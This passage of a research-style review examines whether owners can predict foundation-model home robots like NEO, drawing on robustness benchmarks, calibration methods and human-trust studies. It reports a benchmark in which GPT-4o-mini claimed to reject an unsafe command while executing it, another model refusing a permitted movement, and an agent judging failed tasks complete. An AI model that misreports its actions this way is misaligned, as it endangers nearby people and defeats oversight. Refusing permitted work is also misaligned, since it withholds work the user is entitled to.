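Even when an investigator can show that software was moving a robot like NEO, the movement may be hard to explain because no engineer wrote a rule for it. A foundation-model robot runs on a large general-purpose model trained on broad data, and its owner can ask it for almost anything in ordinary words. This makes it more versatile than a robot vacuum, but its owner learns less from watching it.

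### From pictures and a sentence to movement

Many of these robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a verbal instruction, such as "put the mug in the sink", and outputs robot movements.

1. The cameras take pictures, often one from a fixed spot and one from the robot's wrist. The software cuts each picture into patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers.
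2. It also turns the words of the request into lists of numbers.
3. A neural network combines all these numbers. Engineers usually start with a network that has already learned from the internet how pictures relate to text, so it may recognise a mug it has never seen.
4. The network outputs the next movement, again as numbers. A typical research arm needs eight, one for each of its seven joints and one to open or close the gripper.
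5. The arm moves a little, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

In symbols, the model computes

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, \ell)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the cameras and joint sensors register at moment $t$, $\ell$ is the instruction, $a_t$ is the next movement, and $\theta$ is the set of numbers inside the network, often billions of them. Engineers mostly set these numbers by imitation. People steer robot arms through many tasks, and a training program adjusts $\theta$ until the model's movements resemble the ones people steered.

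An early robot vacuum cleaner follows a few rules, such as turning after a bump and backing away from a drop. Testing whether it drives off a table therefore helps its owner predict what it will do at the top of a staircase. When a robot run by a foundation model puts a mug in the sink, its owner sees only how the model responds to one series of images. Whether the robot can do the same with a bowl depends largely on how closely the new scene resembles the model's training examples, which the owner has never seen.

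### Good at one task, bad at the next

Sheidlower and colleagues point out that a model's performance on one task may not indicate its performance on another. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 120 simulated household-style tasks, all of which involved picking things up and putting them somewhere. The best model, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 28.0% of attempts overall. It succeeded in 65.7% on tasks that involved counting, but only 21.0% on tasks that involved spatial relations. An owner who has seen it fetch the right number of blocks may well expect it to put them in the right place.

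The researchers' difficulty ratings only partly predicted success. π0.5 succeeded on 29.7% of attempts at tasks rated "simple", 31.5% at "moderate" ones and 13.5% at "complex" ones. Some categories are small, and the counting figure seems to come from only seven tasks, so the exact differences between categories are uncertain. The simulator ranked four of the models in the same order as tests on real robots did, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample.

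Success rates also fell as tasks got longer. If each step of a chore succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, a ten-step chore succeeds only about 60% of the time. Someone who watches a few steps go well can easily overestimate the robot's chance of finishing the chore.

A finished task can also hide mistakes. In one successful run, the robot dropped a milk jug beside the bin and wrongly put an orange in the bin before completing the job. An owner who came back at the end would not know about either mistake.

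This unevenness also appears outside vision-language-action models. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) tested a system that controls a robot through programs. After a round of improvement, the system poured liquid into a cup in every attempt, but it hung up mugs in 26% of attempts and failed every time it tried to store a laptop and headphones.

### Small changes in the room

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took simulated tasks that many models had almost mastered and changed one thing at a time. The table gives success rates for three of the ten models tested.

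| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% | 95.2% |
| Arm starts in a different position | 6.6% | 37.2% | 50.3% |
| Camera view changed | 15.8% | 59.7% | 4.3% |
| Objects moved or added | 70.4% | 77.1% | 34.3% |
| Request reworded | 61.0% | 81.5% | 71.8% |
| Lighting changed | 79.6% | 85.8% | 59.1% |
| Background changed | 78.5% | 92.4% | 80.0% |

A small shift in viewpoint mostly hindered these models more than bad light did, whereas a person looking for a tin of soup would be hindered more by the bad light. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that other benchmarks have found the same pattern in models. People who imagine themselves in the robot's place will therefore probably misjudge which changes will cause it trouble.

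*AnyCamVLA* (2026) explains that the camera matters so much because these models work from flat images with no information about where the camera is, so they tend to rely on the views they saw in training. A home robot's cameras move with it, so if it stops half a metre from its usual place, its view changes a lot, even though the kitchen looks the same to its owner.

Fei and colleagues also tested whether the models used the instruction. When they left it blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. So a robot that fetches soup on request may only have learned to fetch soup from that table, whatever the request. Its owner could find out by asking for the sauce, but few people would think to test a robot that has just done what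 they wanted.

Newer models handle some of these changes better. On two easy tasks in RoboLab, π0.5 succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts under altered lighting, and in 95% when the researchers moved the objects by up to 20 centimetres. Its success rate fell to 62.5% when they moved the objects by up to 30 centimetres, and to 60% when they shifted the wrist camera.

Wording had a larger effect, with vaguer requests cutting π0.5's success rate from 28.0% to 15.3% across all 120 tasks. The older models may have seemed less sensitive to wording only because they made little use of the words. Developers can also fix one weakness and leave another. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a separate planner interprets each request before the movement model acts, so rewording does little harm, but changing the camera's position cut the success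 rate from 88.6% to 9.8%.

These problems may not last. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) presents a model that keeps working while someone moves the camera by hand. Its remaining failures come mainly from objects at the edge of the camera's view, objects out of reach, and the arm blocking the view. A person in the room could often predict these failures.

*WLA³* (2026) tested a real robot on six tasks while varying object placement, lighting and background. The robot succeeded in 81.9% of attempts with the paper's model and about 66% with π0.5. Both models had trained on demonstrations of those six tasks, so an owner who requests a different task can't count on the same result. In *X2Real* (2026), a simulated test, another recent model's score fell from 53.9% to 34.3% under unfamiliar conditions.

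### When the reply and the movement disagree

A robot's conversation may come from different software than its chores. According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, the robot uses a built-in language model for conversation and a model called Redwood AI to learn and perform chores. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a video in which someone asks a NEO head with no body to pick a film, and it starts one on the television. If the head can do this without hands, an owner can't judge how well a complete NEO will handle a wine glass from how well it converses.

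A robot can also be wrong about what it is currently doing. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested language models that control a humanoid by choosing from ready-made skills, such as walking forward. Each model received five safety rules, including a limit of 30% of full speed when a person is within a metre. It then worked through 100 scripted commands per session, with invented sensor readings.

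In one case, a person 0.6 metres from the robot asked it to move at 50% speed. GPT-4o-mini replied that it had rejected the command, but it had started the movement at the requested speed. A worker who believed the reply would have had no reason to step back. The reply can contradict the movement because the reply and the movement command are separate outputs, and nothing in such a system forces them to agree. Bajrami and colleagues say that the pattern recurred across sessions, but they don't report how often.

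Other models responded differently to similar commands. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to move, although the rules allowed 30% speed, while Gemini 2.5 Flash slowed to 30% and moved. The same model could also vary between sessions: GPT-4o-mini broke the rules 0, 6, 0, 13 and 0 times in five sessions with an identical script. Watching it handle 100 commands without a violation in one session would therefore not have been a good reason to trust it.

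The models in this benchmark are small and well behind today's best, and the main results come from text alone. A preliminary repeat with a simulated humanoid gave similar results. In the only reported check on the physical robot, it correctly stayed still after losing its camera.

### Overtrust in robots that talk

In *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots with language models and concluded that these models often make overtrust worse. They think personalised conversation, awareness of social norms and human likeness make people more willing to trust a robot. People may then take these cues as signs that the robot is more reliable than it is, especially when it sounds confident and does not show its uncertainty.

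This is plausible because a talking robot can fail and still give a sensible-sounding answer, whereas a robot vacuum stuck under the sofa has visibly failed. But the review doesn't estimate how common overtrust is or how much of it language models cause. It cites five studies for its main claim about overtrust and describes the research as largely exploratory. Most of the evidence comes from short encounters, and the literature search ended in July 2025, so the review offers little evidence about people who live with such a robot for months.

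In their review, Wang and colleagues also found that trust is hard to restore after a failure, even with apologies and explanations. They consider the best way to restore it an open question.

### Updates

Owners of early robot vacuum cleaners could rely on what they had learned about the machine as long as it stayed clean and in good repair. But according to The Robot Report, 1X expects its NEO robot to gain abilities with every software update, and 1X (2026) announced a new model that it said would let the robot "turn any request into an AI capability on demand".

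Retraining can quickly make an owner's knowledge of a robot obsolete. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot had to place one shuttlecock on another. With the shuttlecock in an unfamiliar position, the robot failed all ten attempts before retraining and succeeded in seven out of ten afterward.

The program-based system in *PyRUA-REAL* improved from 0% to 86% at stacking bowls but stayed at 29% at making toast. An owner who had learned that the robot couldn't stack bowls would now underestimate it at that task, and she would overestimate it at making toast if she assumed that all its kitchen skills had improved.

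An update can be dangerous if it makes a robot worse at something its owner no longer supervises, and one result in the humanoid benchmark suggests how this could happen. With the full conversation in memory, GPT-4o-mini sometimes kept refusing commands because of a camera fault that had already ended. When Bajrami and colleagues shortened its memory, it stopped doing this, and it less often refused commands without first checking its sensors. But its safety violations rose from an average of 3.8 to 7.2 per session. A user would notice that the robot had become more cooperative but might miss that it was also moving too fast near people.

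### The operator in the headset

Users of home humanoids may not even know whether software is controlling the robot they are watching. So far, most of what outsiders know about NEO comes from 1X and from journalists. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), a deposit buys a place on a waiting list but does not guarantee a delivery date. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) reported in April that the company had booked orders for 10,000 robots in five days, and that some buyers would get theirs in 2026 and others later. The robots leaving the factory at that time were going to 1X's own staff first. In early November, Koetsier still called NEO "upcoming", with deliveries to homes promised by the end of the year.

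On its product page, 1X says that NEO "works autonomously by default" and that buyers can schedule a 1X expert for any chore it doesn't know. But 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that operators will do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. Both statements can be true if "by default" refers to the times when nobody has booked an operator. A buyer could easily take the phrase to mean that the robot does most chores by itself.

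Компьютерра reports that when Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* spent a day with NEO, a remote operator controlled everything it did, which included putting forks in the dishwasher, wiping a table, folding her sweater and fetching water from the fridge. When hosts of a *New York Times* podcast tried the robot, it lost its balance and could not pick something up off the floor, and a person again had to finish its tasks. 1X promises more modest abilities from the first day, such as opening doors, fetching things and turning off lights.

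Even the robot's strength is hard to judge from what buyers are told. The product page lists NEO's lifting capacity as 154 pounds (70 kg). Børnich says it can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things, and Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* concludes that it probably won't help anyone move a bedside table soon. The pre-order terms describe all specifications and illustrations as a general guide, not a warranty.

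To protect privacy, 1X lets operators connect only with the owner's approval and at times the owner has chosen. The owner can also blur people in the operator's view and declare rooms off limits. The robot's ears light up blue while an operator is in control, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

These measures mainly help the person who has the app. A visitor or a child hasn't approved anything and may not know what the blue lights mean, especially since the lights also show things like battery level. Owners can also steer NEO from anywhere with a phone and headset, so a flatmate would need to know whether the lights turn blue then too, and whether the robot stores what it films when its lights are off. Børnich has said that 1X needs customers' data to improve the product.

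People who mistake an operator for software lose privacy and overestimate the robot, but the reverse mistake can be more dangerous. A parent who thinks an operator is watching may leave a toddler with the robot, expecting a person to notice if something goes wrong, when only the software is running.

The Robot Report argues that openness about remote operation would increase consumers' trust. It might, but a list of the chores the robot has completed without help would be more useful to owners trying to predict what it will do.

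### What a demonstration video leaves out

Many people's first evidence about a home humanoid is a video of it succeeding, which is compatible with almost any success rate. If a robot succeeds in 20% of attempts and the company films ten of them, the chance of at least one good take is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

To predict what a robot will do from a demonstration video, a viewer needs to know who or what controlled the robot, how many attempts it took, whether the footage was sped up, and whether the robot had practised in that room. 1X's product page labels the tasks "Walk to Person" and "Put Away Dishes" as "Autonomous", which indicates that no person controls the robot during them, but it gives no success rate for either task.

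A short clip can make an unreliable robot look competent. In *X2Real*, a model called DreamZero completed fewer than 5% of its tasks but scored 34 out of 100 for partial progress. It often completed part of a task before failing, so a clip that stopped early would make it look far more capable than one that showed the whole attempt.

Good hardware also looks impressive on film, but viewers can't see the software. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes NEO's hands, which can sense touch and control their force, but adds that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. Researchers' publications are more informative than advertisements, since they usually give success rates, but Sheidlower and colleagues note that these publications less often describe how a robot failed.

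### Could these robots become easier to predict?

An owner can ask a foundation-model robot what it is going to do, which isn't possible with a vacuum cleaner. Some robots already turn a request into a list of steps before they move, and could show the user that list. A robot that plans with a video model might also show a predicted clip of its next action. If the plan includes putting a wool jumper in the dryer, the owner can find out in time to object.

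A robot's stated plan helps users predict its movement only if the plan controls that movement. The humanoid that claimed to have rejected a command shows that asking a robot is not enough. If a model fetches soup whatever the instruction, even a correct plan would mislead users. Users also can't tell from a plan whether the robot will succeed at what it tries.

People can correct these robots in ordinary language too. The review by Wang and colleagues cites systems that adjust their movements when a person speaks a correction, and *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents its new robot model as "steerable". An owner who can say "a bit to the left" doesn't need to predict every movement, and she can learn from the robot's response whether it understood her.

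Better models would also make people's predictions more accurate, because people mostly expect a robot to succeed and it would do so more often. But, as with self-driving cars, people would get less practice at catching failures.

Corrections are least useful when the robot is moving fast or has already let go of a vase. In the text-only part of the humanoid benchmark, the three cloud-based models typically took four to six seconds to handle a command with the full conversation in memory. A robot would cover roughly six to eight metres in that time at 1.4 metres per second, NEO's listed walking speed. A small model running on a local computer took about 1.3 seconds, but it broke the safety rules 156 times in five sessions.

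## Can people tell when a foundation-model robot will succeed?

Owners need some idea beforehand of whether a robot can do a task, because a spoken correction won't help once it has dropped a vase. In the main experiment on this, people seemed not to make full use of an accurate success rate, though the scoring may partly explain the result. A robot can estimate its own chance of success, but mainly on tasks similar to those it has a record of.

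### Sixteen tasks, four kinds of information

In their kitchen-chore study, Sheidlower and colleagues excluded 11 of their 112 recruits for not finishing or for repeatedly failing checks on whether they had read the information. The 16 tasks, such as lifting the lid off a pan, came from published tests of three robot models and had success rates from 20% to 100%.

Participants judged every task, each time with a different combination of four kinds of information, from none to all four. The table shows the information available for one task, moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door, and how many participants later called each kind useful.

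| Information | Example | Called it useful | Improved predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot's estimated success rate | 1 in 5 | 79% | Yes |
| Robot's estimated failure case | Tries to pick up something else | 63% | No |
| Past success rate on a similar task | 4 in 5, with a can of soup | 84% | No |
| Past failure case on a similar task | Grasped the can, then halted | 71% | No |

The researchers presented the real test results as the robot's estimates, so they did not have to build an estimator. The same results set the odds that the video shown afterwards would be of a success, so about one participant in five saw the robot succeed with the tea bottle.

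The "estimate" was exactly right by design, unlike any estimate a home robot will give. Seven of the 16 rates were based on four successes in five attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 30% to 99%.

All four kinds of information made people feel better informed, and success rates did so more than failure cases. But only the estimated success rate significantly improved their predictions, to 61.9% correct. This measure slightly undervalues failure cases, because the researchers scored only predictions of whether the robot would fail, and knowing that a robot may drop the pan lid helps people predict how it will fail.

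The published success rates allow some comparisons that Sheidlower and colleagues did not make:

| Way of predicting | Expected share correct |
| --- | --- |
| Always guess success | 66% |
| Guess success if the robot's estimate is above 50% | 76% |
| Guess success if the similar task's rate is above 50% | 49% |

Because the videos were drawn at random, a person using only the success rates could expect to score at most 76%. Participants who had the estimate scored 14 points lower.

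Much of the shortfall may have arisen because the researchers counted every "neutral" rating as a prediction of failure. One participant said that estimates below 70% felt "iffy". Such a person may well rate a robot with a 60% success rate "neutral" while still thinking it more likely to succeed than fail. A participant who understood every number but agreed only when it was 80% or above would score about 67%. The 61.9% score therefore does not show that people predict worse than they would by always making the same guess. A yes-or-no question would have given a fairer comparison.

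### The trouble with similar tasks

Participants rated past success on a similar task as useful more often than anything else, and one called real data "tangible evidence" of reliability. But past success on a similar task was a bad guide in this set of 16 tasks, where the correlation between a task's success rate and that of its "similar" task was about −0.5. For example, the same model put soup in the refrigerator four times out of five but succeeded with the tea bottle only once in five.

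Three members of the laboratory watched the videos and chose the similar tasks based on the skills each task required. Their choices look sensible, but in nine of the 16 cases a different model had performed the similar task. The rates are also noisy, with only five to twelve attempts per task, so the negative correlation is probably due to chance. A strongly positive true correlation would still be surprising. Nineteen participants said that they relied on past results only as far as the tasks resembled each other. This is reasonable if people can see the resemblances that affect the robot's performance, but the soup and tea examples suggest that they often can't.

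The choice of tasks may also explain the study's hint of poor calibration, an average estimate of only about 76% when participants were most confident. Eight tasks had success rates of 80% or more, but seven of them were at exactly 80%, and only wiping the cutting board reached 100%, so the eight averaged 82.5%. Participants could hardly have reached a much higher figure unless they had saved their top rating for the cutting board task.

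The researchers also asked 14 people in a university lobby what they would want to know about a robot arm that was putting soup cans on a shelf in front of them. The arm usually succeeded but regularly missed or dropped a can. Most people found all four kinds of information useful, with no significant differences between them. Participants also asked about speed, space and damage, and one worried about a can landing on a ceramic tile floor. The arm ran a model trained only for that task, not a foundation model, and nobody had to predict what it would do. Because the study had only 14 participants, it is most useful as a source of questions that owners may ask.

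### Can a robot estimate its own chances?

Copying people's demonstrations, as *CalVLA* (2026) points out, does not explicitly teach a vision-language-action model whether what it is doing will succeed.

Some models assign probabilities to their possible next movements. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) tested in simulation whether these probabilities could be used to estimate four models' chances of success. The match with actual success rates was poor before the first movement, improved until about halfway through the task, and then levelled off or got worse. A model can assign a very high probability to its next movement even after knocking over the wine bottle it was supposed to put on a rack.

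Zollo and Zemel reworded each request 20 times and averaged the resulting estimates of the robot's chance of success. This cut the calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probability and how often the robot succeeds, by up to about 40%.

A more elaborate method comes from Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*. It shows what a robot needs in order to give an estimate before it moves:

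1. Engineers record the numbers inside the model as it processes successful demonstrations.
2. When a request comes in, a small added network compares the model's current numbers with those records and produces a score, $u$, for how unfamiliar the situation is.
3. Engineers also collect the robot's own past attempts, label each one a success or a failure, and use them to convert the score into a probability.

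The conversion is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha u - \beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated chance of success, and the labelled attempts determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The estimate is lower in less familiar situations, and the robot can recalculate it as it works.

In 151 attempts by a real robot arm, the average calibration error was about 10 percentage points. It was 16 points for folding a towel, which the arm did successfully in 24 of 48 attempts. With estimates this accurate, an owner could tell that the arm is more likely to fail with towels than with cups, but she could learn the same from a simple count of past attempts.

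Identifying which attempts will fail is a harder test of the method. In simulation, Huang and colleagues compared their method with a predictor that always reported the average success rate. The constant predictor had the lower calibration error (1.7 points against 6.2) but could not tell failures from successes. Given a randomly chosen failed attempt and a randomly chosen successful one, their method gave the failed one the lower estimate about 88% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

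The estimates also helped identify which attempts needed help. When an expert program briefly took over in the 10% of simulated attempts that looked riskiest, the success rate rose from 88.7% to 94.7%. Helping in about as many randomly chosen attempts raised it only to 89.7%. But the researchers chose the risky attempts after seeing each one from start to finish, so a robot that has to decide during an attempt would probably gain less.

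### Estimates for a task the robot has never tried

Owners most need an estimate when a request is new, which is also when the robot has the least evidence for one. When Huang and colleagues changed the conditions, they refitted the conversion using labelled attempts made under those conditions. A family asking its robot to hang up a coat for the first time has no such attempts to use.

*SAFE* (2025) tested a failure detector on tasks that were missing from its training. In simulation, the detector ranked a failed attempt as riskier than a successful one about 77% of the time on new tasks, compared with 82% on familiar ones. Methods based on the model's own movement probabilities scored 54% to 62% on new tasks. These results are encouraging, but the new tasks came from the same collections as the familiar ones. The detector also works only during an attempt, so it could stop a robot that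 is about to drop a plate but couldn't warn the owner before the robot starts.

Another approach is to let the robot try the task in a generated video first. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) and compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials. From the videos, they correctly ranked eight versions of a robot model and predicted that an unfamiliar object would harm performance more than an unfamiliar background. The videos also revealed dangerous behaviour. Told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and the real robot did the same when the researchers recreated the scene with props.

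The predicted success rates were too low, though, and each video lasted only eight seconds. Small objects sometimes caused errors, such as an extra object appearing. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an even closer match between predicted and real success rates, with a correlation of 0.983 across six robot models. But each rate is an average over 90 sessions, so an owner who knows which of the six models is best still can't tell whether hers will manage the coat.

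All these estimates may matter less as robots improve. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) let a general-purpose AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, steer a robot arm directly. It succeeded in 104 of 108 real-world trials (96.3%) across twelve tasks, compared with 45.4% and 27.8% for two specialist robot models. In simulation, vague requests hardly affected this kind of system. Claude's successful trials took 280 seconds on average, while the specialist models took about a minute or less.

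Someone who always expected that arm to succeed would be right 96% of the time but would get little practice at recognising its failures.

The system may not recognise its failures either. In one group of simulated tasks, it judged the job complete in almost all the attempts that the benchmark marked as failures. Bagherieh and colleagues mainly blame the benchmark, whose instructions left out details such as how far a drawer had to open. Owners leave out such details too, and a robot that records a half-open drawer as a success will add a wrong label to the record it needs for its next estimate.

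### What people conclude from one success

An owner who has no estimate of how likely a robot is to succeed has to generalise from what she has seen it do. The best evidence on how people do this comes from chat models. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such generalisation, using questions from 79 kinds of task. In each example, a participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate.

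For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They seemed to treat a question about a television sitcom as irrelevant to arithmetic. When they did generalise, they could be badly wrong. Llama-2, for example, correctly tracked which positions some footballers had swapped, then failed on an almost identical question. Wrong answers were also more likely than right ones to change someone's estimate, with average chances of 46% and 32% in a statistical model of the survey data.

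Vafa and colleagues point out that a more capable machine can therefore perform worse in use. A user's actual success rate is

$$\sum_x h(x)\,t(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is the share of her requests that are for task $x$, and $t(x)$ is 1 if the machine can do that task and 0 if it can't. Suppose one robot can only fetch cans, and its owner never asks for anything else. Every request succeeds. A second robot can also carry wine glasses to the table but cannot put them on a shelf. Its owner sees it carry a glass, assumes it can do both, and divides her requests equally among the three jobs. A third of them now fail, and they are the ones with the glasses.

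The chat-model evidence for this effect is thin. Of eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when users needed to be only 50% sure before relying on a model, and worst when they had to be 99% sure. But at 99% the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and they came from simulated beliefs rather than from people choosing what to ask. The models are also several generations old.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in varying order, and learned after every round whether the assistant had been right.

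Participants carried their beliefs about the assistant from one task to the next. Someone whose opinion of the assistant was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an opinion 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a departure from rationality, which seems too strict, because participants knew they were using the same assistant, and a system that is bad at one task may well be bad at another.

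Within each task, people changed their minds about half as much as they should have by the standard formula:

$$\text{new belief} = \frac{Sp + c}{S + c + f}$$

Here $p$ is the starting belief, $S$ is how many observations that belief is worth, and $c$ and $f$ are the numbers of successes and failures seen since. With $S = 10$, an owner who starts out 70% confident that the robot will succeed should drop to about 64% after one failure. If she adjusted her belief by only half as much, she would drop to about 67%.

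*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes a simpler pattern behind the average. People left their stated belief unchanged in 67.3% of rounds. When they did change it, they moved by nearly the full amount on average. Some of the unchanged answers may only reflect rounding or boredom, since participants had to give a number 30 times.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. People also seem to expect AI to choose as they would. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to what people chose on average than to what GPT-4o chose.

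None of these experiments involved a robot. Robot owners will probably also carry a general impression from one chore to the next, but that is conjecture. An owner can see how her robot failed, which may help her tell a weak grip from a misunderstood request. But she rarely gets ten quick rounds with clear feedback, and a robot's success can depend on details that a person would ignore, such as the angle of a camera.

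### When the label outlasts the experience

Owners also base their expectations on what the manufacturer has told them. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each read a page about one of six chat models that described it accurately, as a better model or as a worse one. Participants then worked with the model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

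Before starting, people with an oversold model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and people with an undersold one rated it at 4.79. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed, even though the study's design gave the oversold group weaker models on average.

The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, not the label. People's ratings rose when the model met their expectations and when they felt more confident working with it, but the quality of the work did not predict how ratings changed.

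Similarly, an impressive product page would probably still influence a buyer's opinion of a home robot after it has done several chores. This too is conjecture, and Morabito and colleagues measured opinions, not predictions. A robot's broken glass is harder to overlook than a chat model's weak joke, so experience may correct an oversold robot's reputation faster than an oversold chat model's. But if a robot is undersold and its owner never lets it handle glasses, she would not learn that she has underestimated it.

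## Do explanations, training and warnings improve predictions?

When experience does not correct an owner's wrong idea of her robot, the manufacturer or the robot itself could try to correct it. The manufacturer can teach her how the robot works before she uses it, or warn her about what it does badly. The robot can explain a failure afterwards, or correct a particular mistake while she is working with it. Experiments suggest that some of these methods help people work out what went wrong and how to fix it. There is much less evidence that they help people predict what the robot will do next, mainly because researchers have rarely asked people to make such predictions.

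### Teaching people how the robot works

Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020), in *Why robots should be technical*, tested two ways of teaching people about a robot that learned the names of objects. The robot had three limitations that a newcomer would be unlikely to guess:

- It identified objects by printed markers similar to QR codes, so it could not recognise a cup by its shape.
- It accepted only certain phrases.
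- It had to see an object before it heard the object's name.

The researchers analysed online answers from 122 people in the United States. One group watched an instruction video about the robot's parts and what it used them for. A second saw a live display alongside the videos of the robot at work, showing the markers its camera had detected, the words it had recognised and what it was doing. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither.

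All participants watched one successful session and then three failures. In each failure, a person broke one of the robot's rules by turning the marker away from the camera, saying "It is a cup" instead of "This is a cup", or naming the cup before showing it. The robot said only that something had gone wrong, and they had to explain why.

People who had both the video and the display gave significantly more correct explanations than any other group. Neither helped significantly on its own across the three failures, although the video alone helped people explain the failure with the marker. Hindemith and colleagues think the video taught people what the display meant, and the display let them apply what they had learned. For example, someone who knows that the robot accepts only certain phrases can see "It is a cup" appear in red, the colour for phrases the robot could not interpret.

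The researchers also conclude that the display alone made people worse at explaining errors. Their tests do not support this, since people who had only the display did not differ significantly from people who had neither method. They also overstate the benefits in their abstract, where they write that communicating technical concepts can improve people's mental models but don't mention that only the two methods together did so.

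This experiment measured diagnosis, which is easier than prediction because the robot has already announced that something is wrong. An owner about to say "It is a cup" gets no such hint. Participants could also compare each failure with the successful session they had just watched, and many of those who spotted the wrong phrase or the wrong order made that comparison.

It is also unclear how well such lessons would work for a foundation-model robot. "It only recognises markers" is a short rule that covers every object in the house, but nobody can give an owner an equally short rule for which mugs a robot running a vision-language-action model will manage to pick up.

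Anyone teaching people about even a simpler robot has to decide what to leave out. In *What you need to know about a learning robot*, Beierling, Richter and colleagues (2023) compared how nine experts and ten people without a technical background described a robot arm that learned to play miniature golf. The arm showed each user two strokes at a time, and the user could give a heart to either, both or neither.

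The experts had written their explanations of the learning method for ordinary readers, but nearly all the explanations used ideas that those readers did not know. Users had worked out some things on their own, such as that the arm varied its strokes at random. They knew that they were rating the strokes, but not how the arm used the ratings, and they thought it learned in a similar way to a person.

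This misunderstanding can spoil the robot's training. Beierling and colleagues cite earlier research in which people used rewards to motivate a robot, and those rewards gave too much weight to whatever it had just done. Similarly, someone teaching a robot golf who gives it a heart after a poor stroke, to be kind, would make it more likely to repeat that stroke.

Beierling and colleagues recommend explaining only what users misunderstand or don't know, which would keep the explanation short. They did not test whether this helps people teach a robot or predict what it will do. What ten people misunderstood about one golf-playing robot arm also may not apply to other robots.

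### Feedback while a person teaches the robot

People can also learn about a robot from feedback on how they are teaching it. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot a puzzle similar to sudoku, with coloured shapes of three sizes instead of digits. In each of up to 25 rounds, participants showed the robot three pieces and wrote, in at most ten words, what they meant to teach. The robot learned only from the pieces, not the words. For example, three blue pieces taught it the idea of blue, and three pieces of different colours taught it that colours must differ.

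A separate program used a language model to compare what the participant had meant to teach with what the robot had learned. It then calculated a mismatch score for the round:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{number of learned concepts that the person meant to teach}}{\text{number of learned concepts}}$$

If the robot learned nothing, the score was 1. The program based its feedback on the average score from all the rounds so far.

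The formula does not match one of the paper's examples. In the example, a participant means to teach different shapes and different colours, but the robot learns only about colours. The formula gives 0, a perfect match, because the participant did mean to teach the one concept the robot learned. The paper gives 0.5, which would be correct if the program divided by the number of concepts the participant meant to teach. It is unclear which version produced the feedback in the experiment.

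Fifty people received this feedback. Another fifty were told only whether the robot had learned anything in the last round, and the rest got no feedback from the program.

| Feedback | Teaching score, share of maximum | "I have a correct mental model" (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compared with what the person meant to teach | 80.9% | 2.06 |
| Whether the robot learned anything | 73.4% | 2.24 |
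| None | 68.3% | 2.28 |

The mismatch feedback was clearly better than none. Its advantage over the simpler feedback is doubtful, because the difference was barely significant on a one-sided test and would not have been significant on the more usual two-sided test. But there is good reason to expect some advantage. Someone who wants to teach the robot "large" but shows it three small pieces teaches it "small". With the simpler feedback, she would receive praise and might repeat the mistake.

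Participants who got the mismatch feedback taught better but did not feel they understood the robot any better. They may have been right, since people can improve by dropping whatever gets bad feedback without knowing what was wrong with it. They were also very frustrated, at 4.56 out of 5, though the other groups were nearly as frustrated.

Richter and colleagues came close to testing how well people predict what a robot will learn. A participant who lays out three pieces and writes "unique colors" is more or less forecasting what the robot will learn from them. If these statements matched what the robot learned more closely over the 25 rounds, that would be good evidence that people had learned to predict it. The paper reports how much each group taught the robot, but not how each group's mismatch scores changed.

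The method also requires knowing exactly what the robot has learned. This is easy with a virtual robot whose concepts are either on or off, but much harder with a home robot that has learned by watching its owner fold three towels.

### Lowering expectations in advance

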